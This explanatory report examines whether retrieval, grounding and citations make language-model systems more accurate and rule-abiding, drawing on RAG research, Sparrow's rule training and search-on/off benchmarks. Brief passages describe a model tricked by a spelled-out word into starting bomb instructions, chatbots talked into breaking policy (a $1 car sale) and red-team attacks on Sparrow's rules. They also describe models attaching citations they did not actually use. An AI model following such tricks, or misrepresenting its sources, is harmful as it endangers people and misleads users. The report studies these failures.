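# Do Retrieval and Checkable Outputs Make Language-Model Systems More Correct and Less Likely to Break Rules?

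## What grounding, retrieval and checkable outputs are, and what is claimed for them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. By itself, a model answers questions from its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, which stay fixed when the world changes. Developers therefore often connect models to outside material, such as a search engine, a staff handbook or a database of customer records. Retrieval means fetching documents or records from outside the model and putting them in its input before it answers. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a system retrieves passages for a query and the model writes its answer from them. Grounding is a broader term for any arrangement that ties what a system says or does to an identifiable outside source, such as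 a document, a database record or the result returned by a calculator or other tool.

Many of these systems also produce checkable output, which a person or program can test against a source, a rule or a specification with reasonable effort. Examples include an answer that links to its source page and code that comes with tests. Verifiability is the degree to which a system's outputs are checkable, whether or not anyone checks them. Developers and vendors often claim that verifiable systems make fewer mistakes, and sometimes also that they break fewer rules. These are separate claims, because whether an answer is true doesn't determine whether the rules allow it.

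### Answering from memory

In pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, software adjusts the model's parameters until it gives high probability to the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. The parameters come to hold the patterns of grammar and, mixed in with them, a good deal of factual knowledge. To answer a question about someone's birthday, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. No step looks up the birthday. Some date always fits the sentence, so the answer is fluent whether the date is right or wrong.

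A false or unsupported statement presented as fact is a hallucination, though studies draw the boundary in different places. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, count plausible falsehoods, and they proved that pretraining pushes models towards them even when the training text contains no errors. Their proof turns writing into sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and use the model to sort them by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above a certain threshold. Then

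error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with those of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. For a birthday |V|/|E| is small too, because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. A model that cannot sort true birthdays from false ones must therefore often write false ones. For arbitrary facts of this sort the bound takes a simple form: the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries turn up again and again, and models rarely miss them.

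The theorem applies to a model straight after pretraining, and later training removes many of these errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute a good part of the remaining errors to how tests are scored. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

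*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports part of the mechanism behind abstention. A circuit that is on by default leads the model to state that it lacks the information to answer, and a signal for familiar names switches this circuit off. When the researchers artificially activated that signal for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the model consistently stated that Batkin plays chess. The signal can also wrongly switch the circuit off without intervention, when a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person. The method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, but changing the signal changed the answer, so the finding is more than a correlation.

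### How a retrieval system works

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name and the original method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined a search component to BART, a text-generating model with 400 million parameters, and trained the two together on pairs of questions and answers. The order of the steps has changed little since then. Most later systems, however, leave the language model as it is and paste the retrieved text into its input, as Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a review of the field.

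A program begins by splitting the documents into chunks. Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. Splitting can separate a chunk from the context needed to understand it. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* gives the example of a chunk reporting that a company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter, without identifying the company or the quarter. It proposes having a model write a short note that places each chunk in its document, and attaching the note to the chunk before indexing.

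Indexing prepares the chunks for search, usually in two ways. A keyword index records which words occur in which chunk. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system can match a question to chunks by keywords, embeddings or both. The usual keyword method, BM25, gives a high score to chunks that share rare words with the query, with corrections for length and repetition. It will find the page for "Error code TS-999", where an embedding search may return pages on error codes in general, but it misses a passage that makes the same point in other words. Lewis and colleagues compared the two methods by replacing their embedding search with BM25. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the share of exactly right answers fell from 44.0% to 31.8%. On a fact-checking task full of proper names, BM25 did slightly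 better, with 75.1% against 74.5%.

The system then ranks the chunks and keeps the top k, a number the designer chooses. A larger k makes it more likely that the needed passage is included, but it also adds irrelevant text that can distract the model. Anthropic tried 5, 10 and 20 and got the best results with 20. A second program, called a reranker, can sort a longer list more carefully before the top k are chosen. In Anthropic's tests, the share of relevant documents missing from the top 20 was 5.7% with embeddings alone, 2.9% with the explanatory notes and BM25 added, and 1.9% with a reranker added as well.

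Next comes the prompt, the text that the model actually receives. It contains the question, the chosen passages and some instructions. The prompt that Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave to their models is typical: answer only from the numbered passages, end each sentence with exactly one citation, and reply "I don't know" if the passages fall short. The model then generates its answer by the same token-by-token loop as before, except that the passages now shift the probabilities. Lewis and colleagues made this explicit in their version, where the probability of an answer y to a question x is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages z:

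p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The first factor is the search component's score for the passage, and the second is the generator's probability for the answer given that passage. The generator also uses its own memory throughout. On Natural Questions items where none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, Lewis and colleagues' system still answered 11.8% correctly.

The last step is citation, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as asking the model for a citation for each claim. In a plain pipeline, the citation is therefore generated text like the rest of the answer, and no separate mechanism records which passage the model used. In newer "agentic" systems, the model chooses whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, whereas a designer used to fix those choices in advance.

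### Supported and correct

A claim is supported if its cited source states or implies it. It is correct if it is true, or meets the task's requirements, whatever the system cites. In the table's invented example, someone asks when the town library closes on Fridays, and the true answer is 6 pm.

| | Supported by the cited page | Not supported by the cited page |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | The library's current page gives 6 pm. The system answers 6 pm and cites that page. | The system answers 6 pm and cites a page on the library's history that gives no hours. |
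| **False** | A page left over from last year gives 8 pm. The system answers 8 pm and cites that page. | The system answers 9 pm and cites the history page. |

A reader who clicks the link will see that the source supports neither answer in the right-hand column, even though one of them is true. The same reader will accept last year's closing time, because the source supports it. Checking a citation tests whether the source supports the answer, which shows that the answer is correct only to the extent that the source is right.

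A cited passage may support an answer without having been used to produce it. The model can write an answer from memory and then attach whichever passage looks suitable. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, called this post-rationalization and found it in up to 57% of citations. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with better controls on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When they copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode instead. Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. Because the planted words make the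 wrong passage look a little like a source, these rates measure how easily surface wording attracts a citation, not how common bad citations are in ordinary use.

Citations can also be incomplete. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, asked models to list the sentences that had contributed to an answer, then asked the same question again with only those sentences as input. Gemini 2 Flash gave the same answer in 53% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 65% and GPT-4o in 74%. All three were fairly old models by the time the paper appeared. When the listed sentences don't reproduce the answer, a person who wants to verify it has to read the whole document.

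### Three kinds of rule

A rule violation is an output or action that breaks a stated rule, and "rule" refers to at least three things in this literature.

Content rules forbid help with harmful requests. Anthropic's researchers studied a case in which a user had the model spell out "BOMB" from the first letters of an innocent-looking phrase. The model then began to give instructions for making a bomb before it stopped. Accurate instructions would still break the rule, and they would be worse than wrong ones.

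Conduct rules govern how the assistant presents itself and treats the user. A developer might forbid an assistant to pretend to be human. An assistant that tells a user about its two children has broken that rule, even if everything else it says is true and well sourced.

An organisation's own policy sets what its representatives may offer or do. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, list a Chevrolet customer-service chatbot that agreed to sell a late-model car for $1, and an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about whether a ticket qualified for a refund. The airline eventually had to honour the mistaken policy. The Air Canada case was a factual error about a rule. If the chatbot had been able to pay refunds, the same mistake would also have been a violation. Correctness and rule-following are therefore easy to confuse when the subject is a policy.

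### How verifiability is supposed to help

IBM Research's *What is retrieval-augmented generation?* says, as vendors usually do, that retrieval gives the model current, reliable facts and lets users check its sources. It also says that because the model relies less on its parameters, it is less likely to hallucinate or leak sensitive data. Most of these claims are about correctness, but the one about sensitive data is about rule-breaking, since most organisations have rules against disclosing such data. Both kinds of claim depend on several mechanisms, each of which works only under certain conditions.

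The best-supported way that retrieval helps is by supplying more current facts. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leaders' posts that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked one model who held each post, giving it an index of Wikipedia from one date or the other. With the matching index, it correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong index, it correctly named 12% and 4%. Only the index changed, so it caused the difference. The experiment also shows how heavily such a system depends on its documents. For retrieval to make answers more current, someone has to keep the collection up to date and remove superseded versions, the search has to find the right passage, and the model has to follow that passage when it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

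IBM Research compares retrieval to an open-book exam, in the hope that a model with the relevant text available will guess less. In IBM's example, an employee asks how much maternity leave she gets, and a chatbot without retrieval answers, "Take as long as you want." For retrieval to work as hoped, the model must use the passage when it contains the answer and abstain when the passage does not. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by sorting questions by whether the retrieved text held enough information for a definite answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did very well when the text was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it was not. The text was insufficient in 55.4% of cases on Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

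Making models abstain in all those cases would be a poor remedy, because leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Joren and colleagues did better by combining a check on the passages with the model's own confidence, which raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10%. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of their 2026 paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain that the problem persists with retrieval because the usual scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds no clear answer.

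The most direct way retrieval can help a model follow rules is by putting the text of the rule in its prompt. IBM describes an employee named Alice who wants to take holiday in half-days. The system retrieves her leave balance and the company's policy, and the model uses both to answer. This can work only if the search returns the right rule with its exceptions, the rule settles the case, and the model applies it even when the user pushes for something else. It does little for rules about content or conduct unless someone has added those to the collection too. Retrieval may also reduce leaks of sensitive data the model absorbed in training, but it puts Alice's personnel file in the prompt, and a system that retrieves the wrong person's file can leak data that way.

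A checker is a program, model or person that accepts or rejects an output before it is used. It can be used to catch both incorrect and rule-breaking outputs. Stoica and colleagues separate a description of what a task should achieve from one of how to verify the result. For the equation x³ − x = 0 the two coincide, since anyone can put a proposed solution back into the equation. For the $1 car, they suggest setting a minimum price and having a monitor test each offer against it. For invented legal citations, they suggest searching case databases. A checker helps if it covers what matters, if it has few false passes (wrong or rule-breaking outputs that it accepts) and if someone acts on its rejections. A format check, for example, usually confirms that a price is a number but not that the price is sensible.

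Checking also has to be quick enough that people will do it. Lin and colleagues work with journalists who extract officers' names from police use-of-force records, which span more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. The journalists often read each document in full to confirm an answer. A custom keyword search cut reviewing time by a factor of seven, but it missed many passages and produced many false alarms.

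Finally, checkable outputs could give better feedback in training. If a program can mark answers right or wrong, developers can reward the model for right answers many thousands of times without human marking. Stoica and colleagues attribute the strong reasoning results of OpenAI's o1 to tasks with clear specifications. But the reward has to measure the property developers want. Khan and Bhuyan compared their base model with three search agents that other groups had trained from it by rewarding correct final answers. Given the same passages, the agents attached citations to planted words about as often as the base model did, and one did so slightly more often. The test would almost certainly have detected a change of seven percentage points or more. Rewarding correct answers had not taught the agents to cite honestly, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to teach a model to follow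 a refund policy either. Developers who want that have to include a check for rule-breaking in the reward.

### The kinds of study

Researchers test these mechanisms in several ways, some of which give better evidence about cause than others. In a comparison of products, they put the same questions to several systems and count the errors. The results help buyers know what to expect, but they are weak evidence about retrieval itself, because the products also differ in their underlying models, training and instructions. Any of these may be a confounder, a third factor that affects both whether a system is grounded and how well it behaves. In an ablation, researchers avoid much of this problem by switching off one part of a system, such as web search, and keeping the rest the same. Lewis and colleagues did something similar when they exchanged Wikipedia indexes. In a randomised trial, researchers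 assign people or tasks by chance to work with or without a tool, so they can measure its effect on finished work, including whether people check the sources they get. Courts, customers and the press also report incidents, such as the Air Canada refund. One incident proves that a failure can happen in real use, but it can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody counts the conversations that went well.

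## Sparrow: a dialogue agent trained on both evidence and rules

Sparrow is a chatbot that DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, announced in September 2022, some weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It could search the web with Google, and it showed users the passage it had found. DeepMind had also trained it to follow 23 written rules. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) describes it as a research model and a proof of concept. Sparrow was weak by today's standards, but it is still relevant because its developers measured both how well its evidence supported its answers and how often people could trick it into breaking a rule. Few developers had measured both for one system at the time.

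### Three forerunners and a measure

Sparrow drew on three systems from the preceding ten months. Their developers had all faced the problem that people who rate a model's answers cannot easily tell whether a fluent answer is true. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser and had it collect quotations while browsing, so that raters could judge an answer without researching the subject themselves. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred its answers to those people had written using the same browser. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, though only 54% were both true and informative.

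DeepMind's own forerunner to Sparrow was GopherCite, a model with 280 billion parameters that answers a question and adds a quotation, which the software forces to match the source word for word. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) defined the measure used to score GopherCite, which Sparrow's developers later adopted. An answer is plausible if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, and supported if the quotation is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true. Raters must mark an answer unsupported if they know it is false, so the measure catches errors that come from the source only when the rater recognises them.

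GopherCite's best versions gave supported and plausible answers to 80% of 115 real search queries and to 67% of 121 questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Reference answers written by people, with their source paragraphs, scored 83.5% on the search queries. Much of GopherCite's score came from choosing among many answers. The model's first answer was supported and plausible 50% of the time, compared with 80% for the best of 64 answers, chosen by a second model trained on raters' choices. When the system declined to answer the roughly 30% of questions on which it scored lowest, its scores on the rest rose to about 90% for search queries and 80% for ELI5 questions.

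On TruthfulQA, however, GopherCite was no more truthful than before. Menick and colleagues say this is because a supported answer can still be wrong, for instance when its source describes a fictional world. WebGPT did beat GPT-3 on the same questions. The two systems' results may differ partly because WebGPT's developers had asked raters to look for trustworthy references, whereas GopherCite accepted whatever Google returned.

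LaMDA, a Google chatbot with 137 billion parameters, is the closest forerunner to Sparrow because its developers scored grounding and safety separately. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) reported in *LaMDA* that authoritative sources could back up 73.2% of the responses that made claims about the outside world. For safety, they counted how many replies to provocative messages met objectives such as avoiding harmful suggestions and unfair bias. In one sample conversation, a user asks for Ford's share price, and LaMDA looks it up and gives it correctly. When the user then asks whether to buy, LaMDA repeatedly refuses to advise, which reflects safety training separate from its use of search.

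### How DeepMind trained Sparrow

Sparrow began as Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The developers gave it a prompt that described a polite assistant able to use Google, followed by an example conversation. They also used this prompted model, with no further training, as their baseline. At any turn the model could write a search query. A separate program ran the query and added up to 500 characters of the result to the conversation before the model wrote its reply. The user saw the same text beside the reply.

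Glaese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained Sparrow with two kinds of human judgement. For the first, raters saw several replies to the same message, some with evidence and some without, and chose the best. These choices trained a preference reward model, a separate copy of Chinchilla that scores replies by how likely people are to prefer them. Because the raters could see the evidence, the score partly reflects whether a reply needed evidence and whether the evidence was good.

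The other kind of judgement was whether Sparrow had broken a rule. The rules included not pretending to be human, not using stereotypes, not giving medical advice and staying on topic. Each participant tried to talk Sparrow into breaking one rule, and raters judged whether it had. The developers used these judgements to train a rule reward model, which takes a conversation and the text of a rule and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke that rule.

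Reinforcement learning then adjusted Sparrow's parameters so that its replies scored better with both reward models. After training, the full system also used the reward models to choose its replies, a step the developers call reranking. For each turn, it wrote eight candidates, four with search results and four without, and showed the user the one that scored highest.

Splitting "harm" into specific rules made human judgements more consistent. Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations in which participants attacked the prompted model. About half the participants aimed at a specific rule, and the rest at a general ban on harmful statements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, raters reached 0.53 when they judged the specific rules and 0.37 when they judged the general one. Given a violating conversation and a harmless one, a classifier that took the specific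 rules as input ranked the violating one higher about 85% of the time, against 77% for a classifier trained on the same conversations without the rules. However, at least 19 of the conversations aimed at the general ban exposed harms that no specific rule covered, all of them involving misinformation or hazardous information.

### Evidence and correctness

In the best-known result, raters found Sparrow's answers supported and plausible 78% of the time when a question called for facts and Sparrow gave evidence, compared with 61% for the prompted model that always searched. These figures exclude turns where a system gave no evidence. Glaese and colleagues also report how often each version supplied evidence when raters thought a reply needed it. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of turns needing evidence that received a supported and plausible answer.

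| Version | Supported and plausible, when it gave evidence | Gave evidence when needed | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, always searches | 61% | 100% | 61% |
| Prompted model, chooses when to search | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Prompted model, best of eight replies | 71% | 88% | 62% |
| Model fine-tuned on example dialogues, best of eight | 76% | 91% | 69% |
| Sparrow (reinforcement learning, best of eight) | 78% | 84% | 66% |

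On this count, Sparrow's lead over the model that always searched shrinks from 17 points to about 5. The always-searching model had to present something even when Google returned nothing useful, whereas Sparrow could pass over such turns. The product is a little hard on Sparrow, because evidence was not always missed. When raters looked again at the replies in which they had expected evidence and Sparrow gave none, they decided in 51% of cases that evidence would not have helped. The differences among the best versions are also too small to rank them. Sparrow's 78% rests on 220 turns, which gives a 90% confidence interval of about 5 points either way. (Glaese and colleagues print 2.8 points, which is one standard error, although they label it a 90% interval.)

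The score also depends heavily on the questions. On the 121 ELI5 questions that Menick and colleagues used, a version of Sparrow that always searched and picked from four replies scored 54%, and GopherCite scored 59%. But raters who compared the two systems' answers directly preferred Sparrow's 63% of the time.

None of these figures measures whether the answers were true. Glaese and colleagues measured that in a smaller study. They asked participants to ask a chatbot factual questions without trying to trick it, and collected 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with the prompted model, which had search switched off. Some of the researchers then checked each reply against general knowledge and outside sources, setting aside those they were unsure about.

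| | True or mostly true | Fully true |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, never searches | 63% | 44% |
| Sparrow | 82% | 63% |

The 19-point gain is large, but it is weak evidence about search. The authors were marking their own system, and they could often have recognised Sparrow's replies by the attached evidence. Sparrow had also gone through reinforcement learning and reranking, and the prompted model had not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of search. In a cleaner comparison in the same paper, the researchers ran the trained model with and without evidence on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with known answers. Evidence raised accuracy in every group they examined, whether they sorted the questions by the gender, country or occupation of the people involved. This suggests that search caused at least some of the improvement.

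Participants also trusted Sparrow more. After the factual conversations, they rated it "trustworthy" or "very trustworthy" 69% of the time, against 54% for the prompted model. Trust and accuracy rose together in this study, but participants were judging by impression, and 18% of Sparrow's replies were still not even mostly true.

Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that Sparrow saw only one search snippet at a time, often copied it word for word, and could not weigh one source against another. They did not study whether the sources were trustworthy, and they say that anyone who looks for false answers from Sparrow will find them easily.

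### Broken rules

Participants tested rule-following by trying to make each system break one specified rule out of 18. They succeeded in 8% of conversations with Sparrow. DeepMind reported that the prompted model's rate was roughly three times Sparrow's. *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the prompted model's rate as 20%, which is two and a half times Sparrow's.

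This result and the 78% do not support the conclusion that a chatbot which shows its evidence breaks fewer rules. Sparrow had a reward model used only to detect broken rules, and training pushed its replies towards those that scored well on that model. This rule training would probably reduce violations even if Sparrow had never run a search. To find out what evidence contributed, researchers would need to train a version to give good evidence without any reward for following rules, and have the same participants attack it.

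LaMDA comes nearer to such a test, because its developers added the two kinds of training one after the other. In the first round, they trained the model to predict how raters would score a reply for quality and safety, and the system then discarded candidates with a low predicted safety score. In the second, they taught it to send queries to a search tool and correct its drafts. Thoppilan and colleagues report that every measure improved noticeably after the first round, including groundedness, even though the model had not yet learned to search. They claim that the second round raised groundedness further without reducing safety. Quality and safety training therefore also improved grounding, but they offer no sign that grounding made LaMDA safer. Because the order never varied, their comparison can't show how training on search alone would have affected safety.

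### Where search may have made things worse

Training and reranking reduced Sparrow's violations of some rules, but not of the rules against stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. Glaese and colleagues suspect that search was partly responsible. Sparrow often found convincing results to support answers to medical or financial questions, and because the developers had not blocked web forums, it could also find support for stereotypes.

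They offer two other explanations. They had collected less training data on some rules, including these five, out of concern for the raters' well-being. Many of the people who chose between replies for the preference model had also never worked on the rules, so they may have favoured rule-breaking replies without realising it.

Of these explanations, only the shortage of data distinguishes all five rules from the others. Search is unlikely to cause insults, and the rule against financial advice is not among the five that failed to improve, even though Glaese and colleagues mention convincing results on financial topics. The search explanation is more credible for medical advice and stereotypes, where it may have worked together with the raters' lack of training. A rater who doesn't know that the chatbot must not give medical advice has good reason to prefer a medical answer with a solid-looking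 source. The preference model would then learn to reward the reply that the rule forbids. Glaese and colleagues offer these explanations as hypotheses, and the obvious test would be an experiment with search switched off for the affected rules.

The developers had foreseen part of the problem. They wanted Sparrow to withhold evidence when showing it would break a rule, and some of the replies that raters marked as lacking evidence were ones in which Sparrow had rightly refused to answer a medical question. If Sparrow had instead quoted a hospital's website accurately, raters could have judged the answer supported and plausible, but it would still have broken the rule.

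The stereotype rule also failed in a way that individual conversations could not reveal. Glaese and colleagues measured bias on a scale from −1 (the model always challenges stereotypes) to 1 (it always reinforces them). On Winogender, which tests whether a model links pronouns to stereotyped occupations, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.06 to 0.10. On questions that could not be answered from the information given, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories, including age and disability. Much of that increase seems to have come from the trained model saying "I don't know" less often and giving a stereotyped answer instead.

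Later experiments on harmful requests separate the effects of search and safety training more clearly than Sparrow's did. Researchers added retrieval to models that had already been through safety training and found that unsafe answers can become more common.

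## The same model with web search on and off

Sparrow and its baseline differed in training as well as in search. With commercial models, a developer can isolate the effect of search by switching the search tool on or off and changing nothing else.

### GPT-5 and its successors

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a system card, a document in which a developer reports how it tested a model. The card includes error rates for long answers with and without web browsing. The prompts came from public test sets. LongFact asks for detailed accounts of concepts or of particular objects, such as people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies. A grading model split each answer into factual claims and checked them, and the hallucination rate is the share of claims it marked false. The table gives OpenAI's rates with browsing off and on for the "thinking" version of GPT-5, which reasons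 at length before answering, and for o3, an earlier reasoning model.

| | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, browsing off | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| o3, browsing on | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 thinking, browsing off | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5 thinking, browsing on | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Search helped most with biographies, where it removed about three quarters of the false claims for both models. This fits Kalai and colleagues' theorem, since a biography is full of dates and job titles that may appear only once in the training text. LongFact's topics are better documented, and nearly all of GPT-5's claims about them were already correct from memory, so search had little left to correct. With browsing, the smaller o4-mini's rate of false claims rose from 2.3% to 3.1% on LongFact's concepts but fell from 37.7% to 5.1% on FActScore's biographies.

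On FActScore, the newer model made as much difference as search did. GPT-5 without search made fewer errors than o3 with it. Search lowered o3's error rate by 18.5 percentage points but GPT-5's by only 2.7, so how much search helps depends on the model. Anyone who compared GPT-5 with search to o3 without it would find a gap of 23 points and could easily credit all of it to search.

OpenAI also checked answers to prompts from real ChatGPT use, with browsing on for every model. o3 got 12.7% of its claims wrong, and 22.0% of its answers had at least one major error. For GPT-5 thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. Both models could browse, so the difference came from the models, though GPT-5 may have done better partly because it searches more skilfully. GPT-5's error rate on real prompts was also more than four times its rate on any of the public sets with browsing on.

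OpenAI's 2026 system cards cover newer models but don't repeat the comparison between answers with and without search. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. In these, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged error significantly less often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026), the card for an update, reports that the new version of Sol had factual error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's, on prompts OpenAI chose because models tend to get them wrong. That reduction is the gain from a newer model and doesn't measure the effect of search.

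*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) has the best figures for a recent model with and without retrieval. The researchers put 1,000 short factual questions to OpenAI's gpt-5.4, three times each, both with a searchable collection of documents and from memory alone. With the documents, correct answers rose from 28.6% to 94.8%, and wrong ones fell from about 55% to 2%. This is close to a best case, because the researchers built the collection by finding one web document for each question, and 982 of the 1,000 documents contained the answer. When a model searches the open web or a company's files, nobody has checked beforehand that the answer is there.

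### Harder questions

Those 1,000 questions are a cleaned-up selection from SimpleQA, the set on which o4-mini guessed so often. With search, SimpleQA has become too easy to tell good systems apart. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 thinking with web search. About 3% of SimpleQA's items are probably faulty, so even a perfect system would score around 97%. Each question has one short, undisputed answer, often stated on a single page, and once a search engine finds that page, the system has little left to do.

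Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to be difficult even for models that can search. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. The instructions require the model to cite a source for every factual claim.

Fan and colleagues tested two models with and without search. For law, research and medicine, a judging program samples five claims from each answer. It checks whether each cited source exists and whether its full text, including PDFs, supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. In programming, where answers rarely cite sources, the program marks a whole answer as hallucinated if its code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist.

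| Hallucination rate | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Outside programming, these rates measure whether claims are supported, not whether they are correct. Without search, a model has to recall a source as well as the fact, which helps to explain why the rates are so much higher than OpenAI's. Search improved the average rate a lot for both models, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it on law, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming. Both differences are small enough to be chance. In law, the amount of reasoning GPT-5.2 did before answering affected its rate more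 than search did. Without search, its rate ranged from 25.7% to 33.5% across the settings from low to high effort.

The judge is accurate enough to establish the large differences but not the small ones. On more than 120 claims from ten answers, it agreed with two human annotators 97.0% of the time about whether the source existed and 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other about support 92.5% of the time.

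Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately for the research questions. With search on, the share of claims whose cited paper did not exist or had the wrong details fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. Claims that the cited paper failed to support remained more common. Their share fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper stresses that the answers should not change over time.

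One reason is that search often tells a model that a paper exists without giving it the contents. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often and Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopedic pages, which probably explains much of the gap between them. A reader who only checks that a cited paper exists will therefore miss most of the remaining errors. Some errors also spread through a conversation because the model rereads its earlier answers. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared in later ones.

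A model can also get the answer right and the citation wrong. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* describes CiteVQA, a test by researchers at Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. It has 1,897 questions about PDFs averaging 41 pages, and the model must mark the exact paragraph, table or figure that holds the evidence. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 out of 100 for its answers alone, but 59 when the citation also had to be right. The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 76 on this combined measure. The combined score is more useful to a reader who needs to verify an answer.

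Search also helps models find mistakes in existing text. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in factual passages and asked models to detect, locate and correct them. Web results improved the average performance of five open Qwen3 models on all three tasks. The weaker models gained more than the stronger ones, much as o3 gained more than GPT-5 on biographies. Even with search, though, the weaker models could still do worse than the best models without it. Qiu and colleagues attribute this partly to incomplete or irrelevant search results, which the weaker models struggled to filter out.

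### When the model chooses whether to search

In most commercial products, turning on search lets the model choose when to use it. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) studied that choice in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* with 400 multiple-choice questions. Half tested general knowledge that all the models should have. The other half tested facts from news articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025, which, as far as the researchers know, was after the models' training data ended. Every question included the option "not enough information". Five models answered each question once with their vendor's search tool available and once without it.

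On the general questions, all five scored at least 98.5% without search. The news questions separated them.

| News questions | Correct, no search | Correct, search available | Searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 37% | 83% | 92% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 24% | 83% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 59% | not known |
| Mistral Small | 39% | 42% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19% | 26% | 64% (unverified) |

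GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched the web on nearly all the news questions but on only 2 of the 200 general ones. Most of their improvement came from questions on which they had abstained when search was off. With search on, GPT-5 mini's abstentions fell from 50% to 14% of the news questions, and its wrong answers fell from about 14% to under 4%.

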